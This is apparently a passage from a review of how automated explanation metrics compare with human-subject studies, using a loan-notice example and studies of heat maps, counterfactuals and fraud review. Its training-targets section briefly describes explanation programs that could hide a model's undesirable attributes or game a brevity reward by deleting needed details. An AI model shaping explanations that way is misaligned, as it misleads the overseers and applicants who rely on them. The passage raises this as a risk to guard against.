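A correlation of 0.6 on five notices is weak evidence for the metric. Five notices have 120 possible orders, and 21 of those would correlate with the metric's order at 0.6 or higher, so a useless metric would do this well about one time in six. To be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, the correlation has to reach 0.9, which means the two orders can differ only by one swap of neighbouring notices. With nine notices, 0.6 would be enough.

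The metric's ranking and the volunteers' results have the same top two notices, although two random rankings would share a top two one time in ten. If this also happened with several other sets of notices, the lender could reasonably use the metric to make a shortlist and test only the top two with people. It couldn't use the metric to pick the winner, because the volunteers did better with B than with A.

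The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. If 31% of volunteers found the error with B and 30% with A, the order of those two notices would mean very little.

### Heat maps and human performance

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes an experiment in which 320 members of the public judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map or three similar photographs from the training data. The researchers scored two kinds of heat map with three metrics that compare the highlighted area with a box people had drawn around the object. These metrics measure what we call plausibility.

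The scores had little correlation with people's accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for one heat map method on a varied set of photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other comparisons.

However, the researchers calculated these correlations only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The right answer was always "yes", so the correlations can't show whether the metrics predict how well people catch mistakes. The study also guaranteed only two participants for each combination of image and explanation, which makes the accuracy figure for a single image very unreliable.

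Another of their results casts doubt on the assumption that a heat map helps because it is faithful. One group saw heat maps from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. On a mix of ordinary and deliberately manipulated photographs, they were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for the groups with genuine explanations. The differences weren't statistically significant. People who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 72.4% of the time.

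Colin and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, with 1,150 participants and six heat map methods. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without any heat maps. The researchers measured a method's usefulness by

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

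One model told huskies from wolves partly by the background. Grad-CAM was the best method for explaining this model, with an overall utility of 1.34, and the two worst methods had 1.06. On a task with leaves from two plant families, utility ranged from 1.05 to 1.13, and Grad-CAM was no longer among the best. No method significantly helped people predict when a model would confuse two species of fox.

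Faithfulness, measured by deletion, didn't predict these differences. Some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and Colin and colleagues warn that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. That warning goes beyond the evidence, because six methods are too few to establish a negative relationship. Baer and colleagues also point out that such comparisons can't isolate faithfulness, because the methods differ in appearance and complexity too.

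Colin and colleagues also measured the complexity of each heat map by how much a standard image format could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. Their preferred explanation for the failure with foxes is that a heat map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not what it detected there. If both species have similar ears, highlighting the ears doesn't help, however faithful or compact the map is.

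### Changing faithfulness on purpose

Baer and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different methods by setting the level of faithfulness themselves. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip. For one of the four groups, a highlight marked the whole stretch. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only part of the stretch. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 more trials, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

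| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness mattered here, since people did significantly worse at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a plausible range from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. Baer and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold below which further errors make no difference. The simpler explanation for the small drop between 70% and 55% is that people were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

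Even with a perfect highlight, only 23 of the 51 people in the first group got at least 80% of their predictions right. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide, because 37% of the group with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

This is the strongest evidence that faithfulness can affect understanding, because only the position of the highlight changed. But faithfulness here meant overlap with a known answer, so the percentages in the table don't translate into scores on a deletion test, and a developer can't conclude from them that raising a deletion score from 0.70 to 0.85 will help anyone.

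### Newer studies of counterfactuals and fraud

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven metrics for counterfactual explanations, including sparsity and completeness, with ratings from 167 people. The 85 explanations concerned poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all three topics, the only metric that correlated significantly with overall quality (0.31) was the one that measures how clearly the altered case belongs to its new class. Several metrics had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings for mushrooms, while the correlations for obesity were mostly positive. No correlation was significant for heart disease.

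The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer changes in the mushroom explanations. The negative correlation supports this only if they reversed the questionnaire scores first, because 1 was the best rating and 4 the worst. The finding that the pattern differs between topics doesn't depend on whether they reversed the scores.

Combining the metrics didn't help much either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations, and most of their statistical models predicted ratings worse than guessing the average. This is weak evidence against combining metrics, because models with several inputs can easily fit noise when there are only 25 to 30 explanations per topic. The human ratings were imperfect too. One of the five questions was whether the AI model's prediction was accurate, and the answers counted toward the overall quality score. Defenders of automated metrics object to mixing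 judgments of the model with judgments of the explanation in this way.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied decisions as well as opinions. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews in fraud detection and other risk assessments. The explanations used eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they represent a missing feature, and were all displayed the same way.

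No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The version with the best deletion score was the one people were least likely to call clear, and people were less confident when explanations were sparser. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such metrics are useful for debugging but can't replace tests of how people behave.

Their advice is sound, but the study doesn't show that the metrics fail to predict good decisions. The eight versions produced no clear differences in accuracy, so there was little for a metric to predict. The estimates were also imprecise. For the version with the best result, the odds of a correct decision could have been anywhere from about 18% lower to 74% higher than with no explanation. If explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy, a metric's failure to predict confidence may not be a flaw.

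None of these studies justifies treating a slightly better score as evidence that people will understand more. The metrics could still be useful, because many of the comparisons were too noisy or too narrow to detect a modest link between scores and understanding.

### Metrics as training targets

Nauta and colleagues see the greatest promise in using metrics during training, so that developers improve a model's accuracy and its explanations together. In simplified form, the training minimises

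prediction error + λ₁ × (explanation size) + λ₂ × (unfaithfulness),

where the λs set how much each property counts. Existing methods usually include only one or two properties, and Nauta and colleagues would like developers to consider more.

This can work well if it changes the model itself. Suppose our lender's training penalises the number of features, and the new model uses only missed payments and the debt ratio. A two-reason notice then covers every feature the model uses. The new model may predict defaults less accurately, but the lender can measure the drop in accuracy and decide whether it is acceptable.

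Training only the program that writes the notices is riskier, because the notices could get shorter while the model still used all six features. Nauta and colleagues cite the view of Gilpin and others that optimising an explanation to hide a model's undesirable attributes is unethical. A penalty on length could hide such attributes without anyone intending it.

A metric can also stop predicting whether explanations help people once a program is trained to score well on it. Among notices written by people, shorter ones might help applicants find more errors because careful writers tend to be brief. A program rewarded for brevity could instead shorten its notices by deleting the dates and creditors that applicants need to check their records.

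Developers should therefore keep at least one metric out of training and test the finished explanations with new participants. Such a check was revealing in the clothing experiment described earlier.

Human feedback can also be a training target, as Nauta and colleagues suggest, but it needs the same care. A system trained on satisfaction could learn to write pleasant but useless notices, like the placebic explanations Shymanski and colleagues tested. The number of errors people find would therefore be a better target than their ratings.

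### How much human testing a claim needs

The amount of testing should depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. Our lender might make any of these claims about a new notice:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The reasons match the model under a deletion test | A calculation, with random reasons for comparison |
| The notice covers more of the 22-point gap than the old one | A calculation, with the reference applicant stated |
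| Readers can predict the lender's decisions better | A prediction test with people, including a group with no explanation and a placebic group |
| Declined applicants find more errors in their records | A test with declined applicants or similar people, using realistic records |
| The completeness metric can replace such tests | Human results for many notices, including some that played no part in choosing the metric |

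For a claim about readers, I would proceed as follows:

1. Write down who the readers are, what they should be able to do and the smallest improvement that would matter.
2. Look for a study that has already checked the metric with similar readers, tasks and explanations. If there is one, the metric can support the claim for differences at least as large as those in the study.
3. If there isn't, use metrics to reject explanations that misrepresent the model or ask for impossible changes, and to shorten the list of candidates.
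4. Test the remaining candidates with people, and measure what they do as well as what they think. Use more participants, and more realistic conditions, when a bad explanation could cause serious harm.
5. Repeat the test if the readers or the task change, or if the metric becomes a training target.

A music app developer might reasonably stop after the third step and claim only that the app's explanations are accurate and short. Our lender should continue, because an applicant who misses an error could lose a loan.

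A report on a computed score should include the metric's exact definition, its settings and the result for a random explanation. A report on a study with people should include who took part, what each group saw, how many versions the researchers tried and how large the difference was, with its margin of error. If evaluators claim that a metric predicts human results, they should also state whether the correlation compares whole methods or individual explanations, how many were compared and how reliable the human results were.

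Claims about an explanation should match the evidence. After a deletion test, our lender can say that the reasons in its notice match the model under that test, but it can't yet say that the notice helps applicants understand why they were declined.
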